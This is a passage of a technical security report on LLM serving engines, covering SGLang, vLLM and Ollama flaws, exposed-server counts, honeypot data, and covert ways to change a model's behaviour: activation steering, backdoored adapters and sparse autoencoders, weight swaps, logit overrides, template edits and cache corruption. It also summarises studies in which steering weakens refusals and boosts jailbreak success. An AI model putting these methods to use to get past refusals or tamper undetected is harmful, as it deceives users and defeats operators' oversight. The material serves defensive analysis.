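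SGLang's developers fixed both flaws in version 0.5.10 but kept using pickle. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC reported in note VU#281278 that SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, a setting that lets SGLang's processes send each other pickled messages, was still on by default. The developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, and CERT/CC advised operators to turn the setting off in the meantime. Operators who had upgraded to version 0.5.10 in the spring were probably still running servers that exchanged pickled messages internally.

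### SGLang's six flaws of July 2026

Most of CERT/CC's July note covers the six vulnerabilities that drew attention to SGLang's old admin-key default. They are a useful test of the debugging rule because they involve very different features of the same engine.

| Feature | What an attacker could do | Would removing debugging features have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The optional "dumper" subsystem (CVE-2026-15971) | Run code, if the operator had given the dumper a network port | Yes |
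| The /server_info endpoint (CVE-2026-15977) | Read API keys, if the operator had set only the admin key | Yes, if the operator treated it as a debugging page |
| Loading an adapter sent in a request (CVE-2026-15969) | Run code | No, this is an operational control |
| Updating the weights from disk (CVE-2026-15976) | Run code through a malicious weight file | No, this is an operational control |
| Broadcasting the weights to other machines (CVE-2026-15978) | Copy the whole model, if the operator had set no keys | No, this is an operational control |
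| Fetching images for chat requests (CVE-2026-15974) | Read local files and reach internal services | No, this is an ordinary function |

The flaws in adapter loading and weight updates both came from pickle. When loading adapters, SGLang blocked a list of dangerous functions, but the list was incomplete, so an attacker could use one that was not on it. A list of permitted functions would have been safer, because the loader would have rejected any function the developers had forgotten. When updating weights, SGLang could fall back on a loading method that did not restrict files to plain weights.

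Removing debugging features would have prevented at most two of the six flaws. CERT/CC's broader advice is to disable every unused endpoint. On a server that never loads adapters or changes weights while running, following that advice would also have blocked the attacks on the three operational controls. It would not have helped a company that uses the same server for training.

When CERT/CC published the note, no patches were available and its attempts to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers had failed. Operators could only restrict access to the server, change the pickle setting and disable what they did not need.

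### How many servers strangers can reach

Researchers' counts of AI servers open to the public differ by a factor of about ten. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports the largest, 320,102 public services as of 20 April 2025. Hou, Han and colleagues searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for page titles, response headers and port numbers typical of fifteen programs.

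The total includes 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat interface, and 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a programming environment with many other uses, so it is not a count of exposed models. Ollama accounts for 155,423 services, almost half of the total, and vLLM for only 6,077.

For most of the programs, Hou and colleagues then sent requests without credentials to a sample of the servers. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 responded, compared with 10 of 362 vLLM services. About 75% of the Ollama sample responded to a request for the list of models, and 28% responded at the address for deleting a model. The researchers state that they sent only read-only requests, so a response at the deletion address does not prove that a stranger could delete anything.

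The low figure for vLLM may understate its exposure, because the study does not appear to have tested control endpoints such as /pause, which do not require vLLM's API key. The study groups the vLLM endpoints it tested under functions such as generating text, processing images and listing models.

For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) probed Ollama's default port on every public IPv4 address daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. They counted only servers that gave a valid Ollama response. The number rose from 10,473 on the first day to a peak of 16,821 on 25 April 2025, fell to about 11,500 by July and reached 16,059 on the last day.

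The peak came only five days after the FOFA search, which had found more than nine times as many Ollama services. Duplicates may explain some of the difference. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under a single domain name that used only two internet addresses, which Xu and colleagues would have counted as two servers at most. Xu and colleagues may also have missed some servers, because they scanned only one port, from a single location. Outdated entries in the search engine can't explain most of the difference, because four-fifths of Hou and colleagues' sample responded.

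The direct scan probably gives the better estimate of how many Ollama servers a stranger can use at a given time. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that Shodan, another search engine for connected machines, listed nearly 20,000, much closer to the scan than to FOFA's figure. The Hacker News reported that Ollama's memory flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers, but if the scan is roughly right, most of these could not have been publicly reachable.

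Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses over the year. Half appeared on five days or fewer, and about a quarter on only one. But cloud providers reassign addresses, so one server can appear under several during a year.

The scan excluded IPv6 addresses. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) covers part of that space and confirms one exposed Ollama server. But the study covered devices such as routers, which rarely run language models, so the result is weak evidence about IPv6 as a whole.

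Many of these servers are exposed because of how people install the software. Ollama's normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine. But the standard instructions for Docker, a system for running packaged software, open the port on every network interface, and many tutorials include the same setting to allow remote connections. Hammouchi and Lenzini consider public exposure a predictable result when developers assume a trusted network and leave operators to provide it.

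Hou and colleagues recommend that developers disable debugging interfaces by default and require authentication for sensitive functions, such as managing models. But new defaults may take a long time to reach existing servers. Xu and colleagues chose five Ollama vulnerabilities and tracked the addresses running versions too old to include the fix. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% had upgraded at the same address, while 30% to 65% had disappeared.

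The most common Ollama version over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024, which lacks the fix for "Probllama" (CVE-2024-37032), a flaw that lets attackers run code. The share of servers without that fix rose slightly, from 7.88% to 9.27%. Exposed servers as a group seem to become safer mainly when new servers replace old ones, although Xu and colleagues could not tell whether each old server was exploitable, and could not recognise a server that upgraded and moved to a new address. They therefore suggest that cloud companies warn customers whose servers are exposed. The ten largest providers accounted for almost 47% of the study's observations.

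### What visitors do on exposed servers

To find out what happens on such servers, Elzer and colleagues built four decoys that imitate Ollama but have no model behind them. Two gave fixed answers, while the other two remembered each visitor's earlier requests and could respond to simple prompts, such as sums. The researchers placed one of each type with a cloud provider in Frankfurt and the other two on a university network. In the 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

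Most requests (79.36%) were for information about the service or its models. In another 19%, visitors asked the supposed model to process text, usually with trivial prompts such as a multiplication or a request to repeat a word. Elzer and colleagues think visitors used these prompts to check whether a model was working and perhaps to identify it. Visitors asked for harmful material, such as instructions for making drugs, in only 19 prompts.

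The decoys recorded 3,983 attempts to modify the models on the server, or 1.4% of all requests. Of these, 3,832 were requests to download a model, which makes the total less alarming than it sounds. The download requests came from only 45 addresses, and one decoy received 3,593 of them. More than half used invented model names, probably to test whether the server would accept the command. Another 501 were for "abliterated" models, which no longer refuse harmful requests because someone has altered their weights. The remaining attempts were 121 to create a model, 24 to upload one from the server and 6 to delete one.

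Some of the rarer attempts were clearly hostile. Visitors tried to create models whose settings contained a cryptocurrency mining program. Others entered file paths instead of model names to reach passwords and cloud credentials. In 27 requests, visitors tried to add instructions that would make a model generate messages claiming that the system had been hacked and asking users for bitcoin. In 29 cases, they gave a new model the name of an official one, either to test the server's access controls or to trick people into using an altered model.

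The totals don't measure the number of attackers. Search engines and researchers also scan public servers, and a few visitors sent a large share of the traffic, including one that made 63,690 requests to a single decoy. The decoys had no real model or data to steal, so they could not show what an attacker would do after a successful attack.

Elzer and colleagues imitated only Ollama's standard interface, so their results do not show how often attackers look for profiling pages or for the control endpoints in vLLM and SGLang. The hostile visitors to the decoys used ordinary functions for creating, downloading, uploading and prompting models, so disabling debugging features would not have stopped any of them. Requiring a password would have stopped those who didn't have it.

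## Changing behaviour by editing activations at runtime

Visitors to the Ollama honeypots tried to change a model's behaviour by creating altered copies of it. Someone with write access to a model's activations can change its answers without changing its files. Researchers developed this technique, called activation steering, to study and adjust models on their own machines. Several teams have now built it into fast serving engines, where an operator can apply it to customers' requests.

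### How a forward hook changes an answer

PyTorch calls a forward hook each time its chosen layer runs, and the edit takes four steps:

1. The layer computes its output h, the activation for a token.
2. PyTorch passes h to the hook.
3. The hook returns h' = h + αv. Here v is the steering vector, a direction that shifts the model's behaviour, and α is a number that sets how strongly to apply it.
4. The next layer takes h' as its input in place of h. All later layers, and finally the logits, therefore depend on the edited values.

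Suppose a toy model can answer only "yes" or "no", its activation h has only two numbers, and the hook is on the last layer. Each answer has a score vector, (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 2) for "no". The model scores each answer by multiplying h by the answer's score vector, entry by entry, and adding the results. If h = (2, 1), "yes" scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and "no" scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, so each answer has a probability of 50%.

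Now the hook adds v = (0, −1) with α = 1. The activation becomes (2, 0), "yes" still scores 2 and "no" scores 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 88%. Other values of α give other results:

| α | Edited activation h' | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| 0 (no steering) | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 50% |
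| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 2 | −2 | 98% |

With a negative α, the same vector makes "no" more likely. This is why *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that a direction that makes a model safer may make it less safe if someone reverses its sign.

A real activation has thousands of numbers, and developers usually steer a middle layer. The later layers then combine the edited values in ways nobody can work out by hand, so developers have to test a steering vector to learn what it does.

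The hook doesn't change the weights on disk or in memory, so a checksum of the weights, like the one SGLang-Omni can compute, would be the same with and without steering. An investigator who examined only the model's files would find nothing wrong. Removing the hook would immediately restore the model's normal behaviour.

Steering is harder on a busy server than in a laboratory, because a hook that adds the steering vector v to a layer's whole output steers the responses to every customer whose request is in the same batch. To steer only one customer's responses, the hook has to identify the tokens that belong to that customer's request. Steering can also be lost when the engine recomputes its KV cache. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used forward hooks in an older version of vLLM and had to check for this, because the engine recomputed the cache without the steering.

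Developers often find a steering vector by comparing a model's activations on different prompts. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, gave a model some prompts that encouraged a behaviour and others that discouraged it or were neutral. They recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one average from the other. Developers can also get vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, and each feature has a direction that a developer can add to the activations.

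A hook can also read one layer and use the result to decide whether to edit another. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) gives the example of a safety feature that compares the activation at layer 12 with a known pattern. If the two are similar enough, it adds a vector at layers 15 to 23 that makes the model refuse. Removing write access from a server would also remove this kind of protection.

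### IBM's vLLM Hook

SGLang includes forward hooks as a start-up option. vLLM has no built-in equivalent, but IBM researchers have written an open-source plug-in that adds one. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the plug-in and argues for using it in production, because a company can't take a model offline to retrain it every time somebody finds a fault, but can use steering to patch the model while it runs.

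The plug-in has two modes. In passive programming, it copies chosen internal values for later analysis without affecting the model's answer. In active programming, it changes the answer by changing those values. Ko and colleagues demonstrate eight uses, seven of them passive, such as detecting hidden instructions in a document or ranking search results. The active use is steering, which in their example makes a model follow instructions more closely.

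A configuration file specifies the model and the layers or attention heads the plug-in should use. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that determine how much each earlier token matters to the current one. In Ko and colleagues' example, the file lists 41 heads in one of IBM's Granite models and sets the plug-in to record a value only for the last token of the prompt. For steering, the file gives the method, the strength, the layers and the location of the vector.

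Developers work out these settings on an ordinary copy of the model, outside vLLM, then write them into the file and load it on the server. Other developers can reuse the file without repeating that work. Ko and colleagues encourage developers to share their files and to use as few hooks as possible, since each hook takes time and memory.

Inside vLLM, a "worker" reads or edits the model's internal values. Version 1 of the plug-in has three workers. One records activations, one records the values from which the model computes attention, and one steers the model. After a run that only records, an "analyzer" turns the recorded values into a score, for example the probability that an answer is made up.

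A request can override the steering settings in the file, including the vector itself. This is useful for a company that wants to steer its customer-service bot but not its coding assistant. However, anyone allowed to send overrides has write access to the model's activations, so an operator who opens such a server to outside customers has to decide which of them can send overrides. The operator can't enforce that decision with a single API key that gives all customers the same permissions.

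vLLM adds the plug-in's code to its own GPU workers through a start-up setting. Only someone who controls how the server starts can install the plug-in, but once it is there, its methods are part of the worker. A stranger who could reach /collective_rpc, the development endpoint that runs any method the caller names, could presumably run the plug-in's methods as well.

### Eager and compiled execution

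Until recently, steering a model on a serving engine usually made the engine much slower. A GPU runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. In eager execution, the CPU launches the kernels one at a time, and Python code such as a forward hook can run between launches.

Launching thousands of short kernels separately wastes time, so engines use CUDA graphs, which *CoRun* (2026) explains in detail. The engine records a sequence of kernels once, along with the memory addresses they use, then replays the sequence with a single launch. Each recording works only for a fixed number of tokens, so the engine makes several for different sizes and pads each batch to fit. For example, a batch of 31 tokens can use the recording for 32 with one dummy token.

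No Python runs during a replay, so the engine never calls a hook written in Python. This does not by itself make an optimised server safe from this kind of editing. To use such a hook, an engineer would have to switch the server to eager mode, and customers could notice the delay. Blum and colleagues measured this delay with two popular research tools that use eager execution. When they steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average wait between tokens was 154% longer with NNsight and 443% longer with TransformerLens than with vLLM without steering.

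However, a graph repeats whatever the engine recorded, so every replay includes the edit if it is a GPU kernel and was part of the model before recording. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) uses this method to read activations for a safety monitor. In version 1 of vLLM Hook, all three workers build their operations into the graph by default, which Ko and colleagues say adds only a small delay. The plug-in can still install ordinary forward hooks, but they run only in eager mode.

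After an edit is recorded, the engine can still change its settings between replays by overwriting the values at the fixed memory address the graph reads from. OrigaMI, which Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, keeps a table at one such address with a yes-or-no entry for each request and each function. The engine rewrites the table at every step, so it can steer one customer's tokens without affecting another's in the same batch.

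Steering one layer with OrigaMI lengthened the wait between tokens by 1.2%. Blum and colleagues also ran nine reading and steering methods, one at a time, on models with up to 123 billion weights. This reduced the server's throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second, by 1.84% on average. Running six methods at once reduced it by 9.7%. EasySteer, another steering tool for vLLM, was about as fast for simple edits, but more complicated edits reduced its throughput by up to 39%.

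Compiled execution is therefore a weak barrier to steering. It stops someone who can attach a Python hook to a running engine but can't restart it or change how it starts. A restart took Blum and colleagues 28 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B and a minute with a larger model, and an operator would probably notice that the server had stopped answering requests. But someone who controls the start-up settings can include the edit in the recording. OrigaMI can then switch the edit on in microseconds, and the edit has no measurable effect on speed while it is off, so operators can't rely on a slowdown to detect steering.

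Blum and colleagues wanted to make internal access practical for production, but they acknowledge that OrigaMI isn't ready for production use. It doesn't strictly separate the memory of the functions it runs, and it doesn't check that the kernels developers add are safe to record. A faulty or malicious function could presumably interfere with a safety monitor on the same server.

### How harmless steering weakens refusals

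Developers mostly steer models for harmless reasons, such as getting answers in a particular format. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such steering makes a model easier to misuse. In its experiments, only the developer could steer the model, while the attacker could send prompts and read the answers, like any customer.

The experiments tested two kinds of steering vector, both made from harmless data, on three small open models (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it). One was meant to stop the models from refusing reasonable requests, and the other to make them answer in JSON. Both worked. For example, Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of its answers in valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

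Xiong and colleagues then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used a classifier to count harmful answers. Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests without steering and to 38.5% with the vector against needless refusals. This increase is not very surprising, since the vector was supposed to make the model more compliant. Llama-2 refused every request without steering, but with JSON steering it gave harmful answers to 11.5%. This result is more worrying, because answer formats have nothing to do with safety.

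Steering also helped three automated attacks, which keep rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. These are the shares of harmful requests on which they succeeded against Llama-2:

| Attack | Requests tested | No steering | Steering against refusals | Steering for JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

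The CoP results are the most reliable, but they also show that the model was easy to attack even without steering. The test used only 50 requests, so the increases for JSON steering under PAIR and TAP are two and three requests, which could be chance.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering weakens refusals by changing the first few words of the answer. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket tends to answer. They compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave to each successive token and found the largest differences at the start of the answer.

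The toy example helps explain how a vector for JSON can affect refusals. Suppose the model refuses when a score w · h is high enough, where w is a direction that represents harmfulness and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Steering changes the score to w · h + α(w · v). In the toy model, if "no" stands for a refusal, then w = (0, 2), w · v = −2, and the score for refusing falls by 2. A vector leaves refusals unaffected only if w · v is close to zero, and the usual way of making a JSON vector does not ensure that. Real models are more complicated, but Xiong and colleagues found that their vectors moved the activations of many harmful requests towards those of harmless ones.

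Other researchers have found similar effects with other vectors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. When they steered a Qwen model with 14 billion weights towards "self-awareness", the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4% to 42%. Combining the steering with a simple attack raised the share to 80%.

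Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that even a random vector can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They added random directions to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models and sent them 100 harmful requests from another test set, JailbreakBench. In the first version of the paper, the compliance rate rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives a lower range of 1% to 13%.

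The random vectors were large, 0.75 to 2 times the length of a typical activation, so it makes sense that they disturbed more than one behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent answers as safe, so the harmful answers were not just gibberish that the judging model had misread.

They also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. They first reported that these features weakened refusals slightly more than random directions did, but in the later abstract they call the effect "comparable". Some of the most effective features represented harmless concepts, such as "brand identity". A feature that worked on one request often failed on another, and none worked on even half of the 100 requests. To ban dangerous features, an operator would have to test each one against every kind of harmful request, which isn't practical.

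An attacker can also combine several weak vectors into a stronger one. Korznikov and colleagues combined random vectors into one that worked on many requests they had not used to make it. Falcon3-7B complied with 63.4% of the requests under the combined vector, up from 5.7% under random ones. Llama3-70B complied with 50.4%, about double its rate under random vectors, but the method was much less effective on one of the Qwen models. The researchers needed only to choose the vector and see the answers, without access to the weights or logits. A customer who can override the steering settings in a request would be able to do both.

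Steering can also make a model safer. The experiments in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* made models more resistant to a jailbreak prompt. Xiong and colleagues reduced the side effects of their vector by including harmful requests in the data they computed it from, although they call this result preliminary. They advise developers to treat a steering vector as a software patch and to attack the steered model themselves before release, and again whenever they change the vector, the layers or the strength. This seems to me the right minimum, because safety tests on the unsteered model don't cover the model that customers use.

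### Where steering fails

Steering is better at changing a model's general manner than at making it produce particular content. Bas and Novak tried to produce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, first by steering and then by describing the behaviour in the prompt. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
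| Undesirable behaviour, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate or a vegan activist | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak think a steering vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply facts. A model can be more outgoing in any conversation, but it has to recall details of Marie Curie's life to answer as her. In tests of simple formatting, steering could make the model use double spaces, but it was worse than a prompt at making it write in capital letters.

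Steering also made the answers worse. Their average relevance score was 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompts, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Stronger steering produced more of the desired behaviour up to a point, but beyond that the behaviour weakened and the text became incoherent. The averages seem to include trials at excessive strengths, so a careful operator would probably do better. Bas and Novak also steered only one layer of one model, and other layers may suit other behaviours.

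The study found no way to predict which steering vectors would work. Vectors that separated examples of a behaviour more clearly from counterexamples were no more effective (the correlation was −0.045 across the 50 behaviours). Building a vector from more examples helped, because the model could then tolerate stronger steering.

Because of these limits, an attacker would probably find steering too crude to make a model give one specific false answer, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. Making the model careless or prone to inventing things would be easier. Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to produce, and steering raised its score more than 60 points above what a prompt achieved. For undesirable behaviour as a whole, though, steering beat a prompt by only about two points, so an attacker who can already write the prompt gains little from steering on average. Steering is more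 useful to an attacker who wants to change the answers to other people's prompts.

### Evidence from commercial services

In all these studies, the people steering the model already had permission to edit its activations. The studies show what steering can do, but not how an outsider would gain that access on a company's server. Most of the models were also small, and several were old, such as Llama-2, which dates from 2023. The results don't establish how the largest current models would respond, or how much of the steered output would get past the separate filters that many companies apply.

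Korznikov and colleagues came closest to testing a commercial service. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a public interface that let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B with features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose the "brand identity" feature, left the strength at Goodfire's default and sent harmful requests. The model wrote a scam email after first refusing, and answered another request by presenting the harmful content as fiction. The researchers used steering as any Goodfire customer could, without breaking into anything.

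The steering studies, the CERT/CC and Oligo reports on vulnerable AI servers, and the honeypot records describe no case of an attacker editing the activations of a commercial service's model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the honeypots had no model to steer and an operator who checked the weights after an attack would find them unchanged. But an attacker who can run code on a server can also steal the model or read customers' conversations, and may have no reason to steer the model.

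An attacker might not need access to the server if the operator downloads steering files from strangers. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026) found that tampering with shared steering data can weaken a model's refusals while the steering still appears to work as advertised. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) showed that a tampered autoencoder can change a model's output without changing the model's own weights.

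## Changing behaviour by replacing weights, adapters or output rules

Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights. Serving engines also have controls that replace the weights, add an adapter, override the choice of tokens or rewrite the model's input text. Operators use all of these for ordinary work. In 2026, researchers found that a customer with no special access can also spoil other customers' answers by sending valid requests that corrupt a shared cache.

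### Replacing the weights of a running model

An official vLLM example replaces a model's weights while it is answering prompts. The example starts the engine with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, sends it a batch of prompts and pauses it partway through the answers. It then overwrites the weights with those of Qwen3-1.7B, a version with further training, and lets the engine continue. A different model therefore finishes the answers in the same process and at the same address.

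Until recently, most reinforcement learning projects wrote their own code for replacing a model's weights in vLLM. In May 2026, vLLM's developers (2026) added a standard version to the engine so that projects would not have to duplicate this work.

Even very large models can be updated quickly. *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), by LMSYS, the research organisation that publishes SGLang's blog, describes a method for models with a trillion weights. The training library verl can also send only the weights that have changed, and according to its documentation, its loader overwrites just those positions in the live model. An attacker with the same access could alter only a small part of a model.

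Restarting the engine normally undoes the change, because the engine reloads the original weights from disk. Some newer features for faster restarts may weaken this safeguard. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) introduces a "weight cache daemon" for SGLang, a separate process that keeps the weights in GPU memory while the engine restarts. It cut the loading time of a trillion-weight model from about 495 seconds to 0.63. The new engine uses the daemon's memory directly instead of copying it, and several engines can share it. The engine first compares its settings with the daemon's record of the model's path, revision and format, but the listed checks don't include the contents of the weights. If someone altered the weights in that memory, the change would presumably survive a restart and affect every engine that shares them. The feature is off by default.

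LMSYS (2025) describes another shortcut, in which a new server copies its weights from one already running. An altered model could spread this way to servers the attacker never accessed.

Restoring the original weights may not immediately restore correct answers. SGLang and vLLM both let callers keep the KV cache after a weight update. If they do, the restored model continues from keys and values that the altered model computed.

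### Adding an adapter

An adapter changes a weight matrix without storing a new copy of it. If W is the original matrix, the model behaves as if the matrix were

W' = W + (α/r)BA

A and B are two thin matrices learned in training. The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B, and α is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. If the weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. But the product BA has the same dimensions as W, so a small file can change every number in W. A real adapter usually contains a pair like this for several matrices in each layer.

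Unlike a fixed steering vector, an adapter can affect different prompts differently. In the toy model from the steering example, the score vectors (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 2) for "no" are the rows of a weight matrix. Suppose α and r are both 1, B is the column (2, 0) and A is the row (−1, 2). The adapter then adds 2 × (−1, 2) = (−2, 4) to the "yes" row, which becomes (−1, 4), and leaves the "no" row unchanged.

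| Activation for the prompt | "Yes" and "no" scores without the adapter | Probability of "yes" | Scores with the adapter | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 2 | 50% | 2 and 2 | 50% |
| (2, 3) | 2 and 6 | 2% | 10 and 6 | 98% |

A tester who tried only the first prompt would conclude that the adapter did nothing. Researchers have built full-sized networks with the same property. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites earlier work on these "backdoored" networks, which behave normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

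An adapter affects only the requests that use it. An attacker who replaces one company's adapter could therefore change the answers that company's users receive, while everyone else on the server sees nothing unusual. An adapter loaded through an endpoint disappears when the engine restarts, unless the start-up settings or another program loads it again.

### Overriding the choice of tokens

Steering is too crude to make a model produce an exact sentence, but a logit processor can do so easily. At each step, it can forbid every token except one, so the engine must output that token regardless of what the model computed.

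Dynamo has a test feature that overrides the model's output. According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, setting one environment variable makes the model answer "Hello world!" to an ordinary chat request, so that developers can confirm that the engine is calling their logit processor. The test requires no change to the model or the engine's code, so checking a hash of the weights would not reveal the altered answers.

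NVIDIA doesn't intend the feature for production. It records every request and never deletes the records, so its memory use grows as long as the process runs. Turning the feature on also turns on SGLang's option for custom logit processors, which SGLang's developers keep disabled for security. An operator who copied this variable from a test machine would also remove that protection, though an outsider would still need a way to send code to SGLang.

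A rule that intervened only when the model was about to recommend a product would be much harder to notice than one that made the server always reply "Hello world!"

In SGLang, a custom processor sent with a request applies only to that request. A rule the operator sets for the whole server applies to every request and persists across restarts as long as it remains in the start-up settings.

### Changing the chat template

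Someone who can edit the chat template, which formats each conversation for the model, can add a sentence to every conversation or leave out the operator's instructions without the user seeing the change.

One added sentence can change what a model says it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt stating that they were Llama, made by Meta, and then asked them who they were. The models generally said they were Llama, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction. A template could insert the same words. Visitors to the Ollama honeypots similarly tried to add ransom messages to a model's instructions.

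Operators usually keep the template in a small file beside the weights, so an edit survives a restart and a checksum of the weights won't detect it.

### Corrupting a shared cache

All these methods require some control over the server. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for ways an ordinary customer could disturb other people's requests. They built GRIEF, a fuzzer (a program that finds faults by sending a system many automatically varied inputs).

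GRIEF is a fuzzer that varies a whole schedule of requests, whereas most fuzzers vary one input at a time. It varies details including when each request starts, which requests share opening text, and when a client cancels or disconnects. It runs each schedule on a live server and monitors response times, memory use and cache activity. It then keeps the schedules that put the server under unusual strain, changes them slightly and runs them again.

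Tiny numerical differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks, so a changed answer doesn't prove a fault. GRIEF replays a suspicious request with random sampling turned off and finds the first token that differs. It treats the difference as noise if the original token was nearly as likely as the new one, and reports a fault if the original was much less likely.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on vLLM and eight on SGLang, using a very small Qwen model to save time. They report 15 vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers have confirmed 10, and two have CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type accounts for only 13:

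| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts data that another uses | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One request severely slows others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A mix of valid requests crashes the server | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The corruption faults are the most serious, because the server gives wrong answers without reporting an error. To test the effect of one of them (CVE-2026-7141), Zhao and colleagues gave school maths problems to Qwen3-8B. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, 48 at a party and 15 from her own mother. The model answered 87 every time the problem ran alone. When the problem ran alongside the triggering request, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials, with reasoning that looked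 normal.

A disturbed answer to another problem was marked wrong for a different reason. The model found the correct answer, 20, and stated it several times, but kept rechecking its work until the text was cut off. The scoring program then took the last number it could find, 40.

The attacker has little control over the result and can't pick a particular victim. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the triggering request with unrelated text, the victims' wrong answers did not change. The fault is therefore useful for making a service unreliable, but not for planting a specific lie. Zhao and colleagues don't estimate how often the fault would affect customers on a commercial server.

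One of the slowdown faults was almost as damaging as a crash. Eight clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. Another client then sent valid requests of a certain kind, one at a time, for 47 minutes. In that time, only 16 requests from the first eight clients received a first token, typically after 19 seconds. The server stayed up and reported no errors, and response times returned to normal as soon as the other client's requests stopped. vLLM's scheduler couldn't share the time more fairly because the operating system kept suspending the loop that drives the whole engine.

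In the SGLang crash, a certain mix of valid requests caused the scheduler's record of active adapters to stop matching the adapters in memory, and a built-in consistency check shut the process down. GRIEF found this in about two minutes. A developer would have had trouble finding the cause from the logs, which showed mostly normal responses until the crash.

The attacker used only documented features, so disabling debugging interfaces would not have prevented any of this. vLLM's developers advise giving each tenant a separate server, which would keep one tenant's requests from affecting another's.

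Engines also keep caches on disk. According to vLLM's security guide, vLLM loads its cache files without any cryptographic check, and some formats can run code. Someone who can write to the cache directory could therefore run their own code, and the altered file would remain after a restart.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Who is affected | Does it survive a restart? | What would reveal it |
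|---|---|---|---|
| Editing activations | One request or everyone, depending on the tool | Only if the start-up settings include it | A review of installed hooks and plug-ins |
| Replacing weights in memory | Everyone who uses the model | Normally not, but it may if the weights stay in GPU memory | A hash of the weights in memory |
| Loading an adapter | Requests that use the adapter, often from one tenant | Only if something loads it again | A list of loaded adapters, with a hash of each |
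| Changing the logit rule | One request or everyone | Only if the start-up settings include it | A comparison of the model's original scores with the chosen tokens |
| Editing the chat template | Everyone whose conversations use it | Yes, if the edit is in a file | A hash of the template, or a log of the full text sent to the model |
| Corrupting the KV cache | Requests that run at the same time or reuse the cached data | No, if the cache is only in memory | Running the same request again on its own |

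A hash of the base model's weights in memory would reveal only changes to those weights, so an operator also has to check the adapters, templates, plug-ins and start-up settings.

### Why simple checks miss changes

The simplest integrity check is to hash the weight file. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes this check in a project that trained a model on computers around the world. Each time the trainer published new weights, every worker downloaded them, computed a SHA-256 hash and discarded the file if the hash didn't match the trainer's. This catches a damaged or substituted download, but not a later change to the copy in GPU memory.

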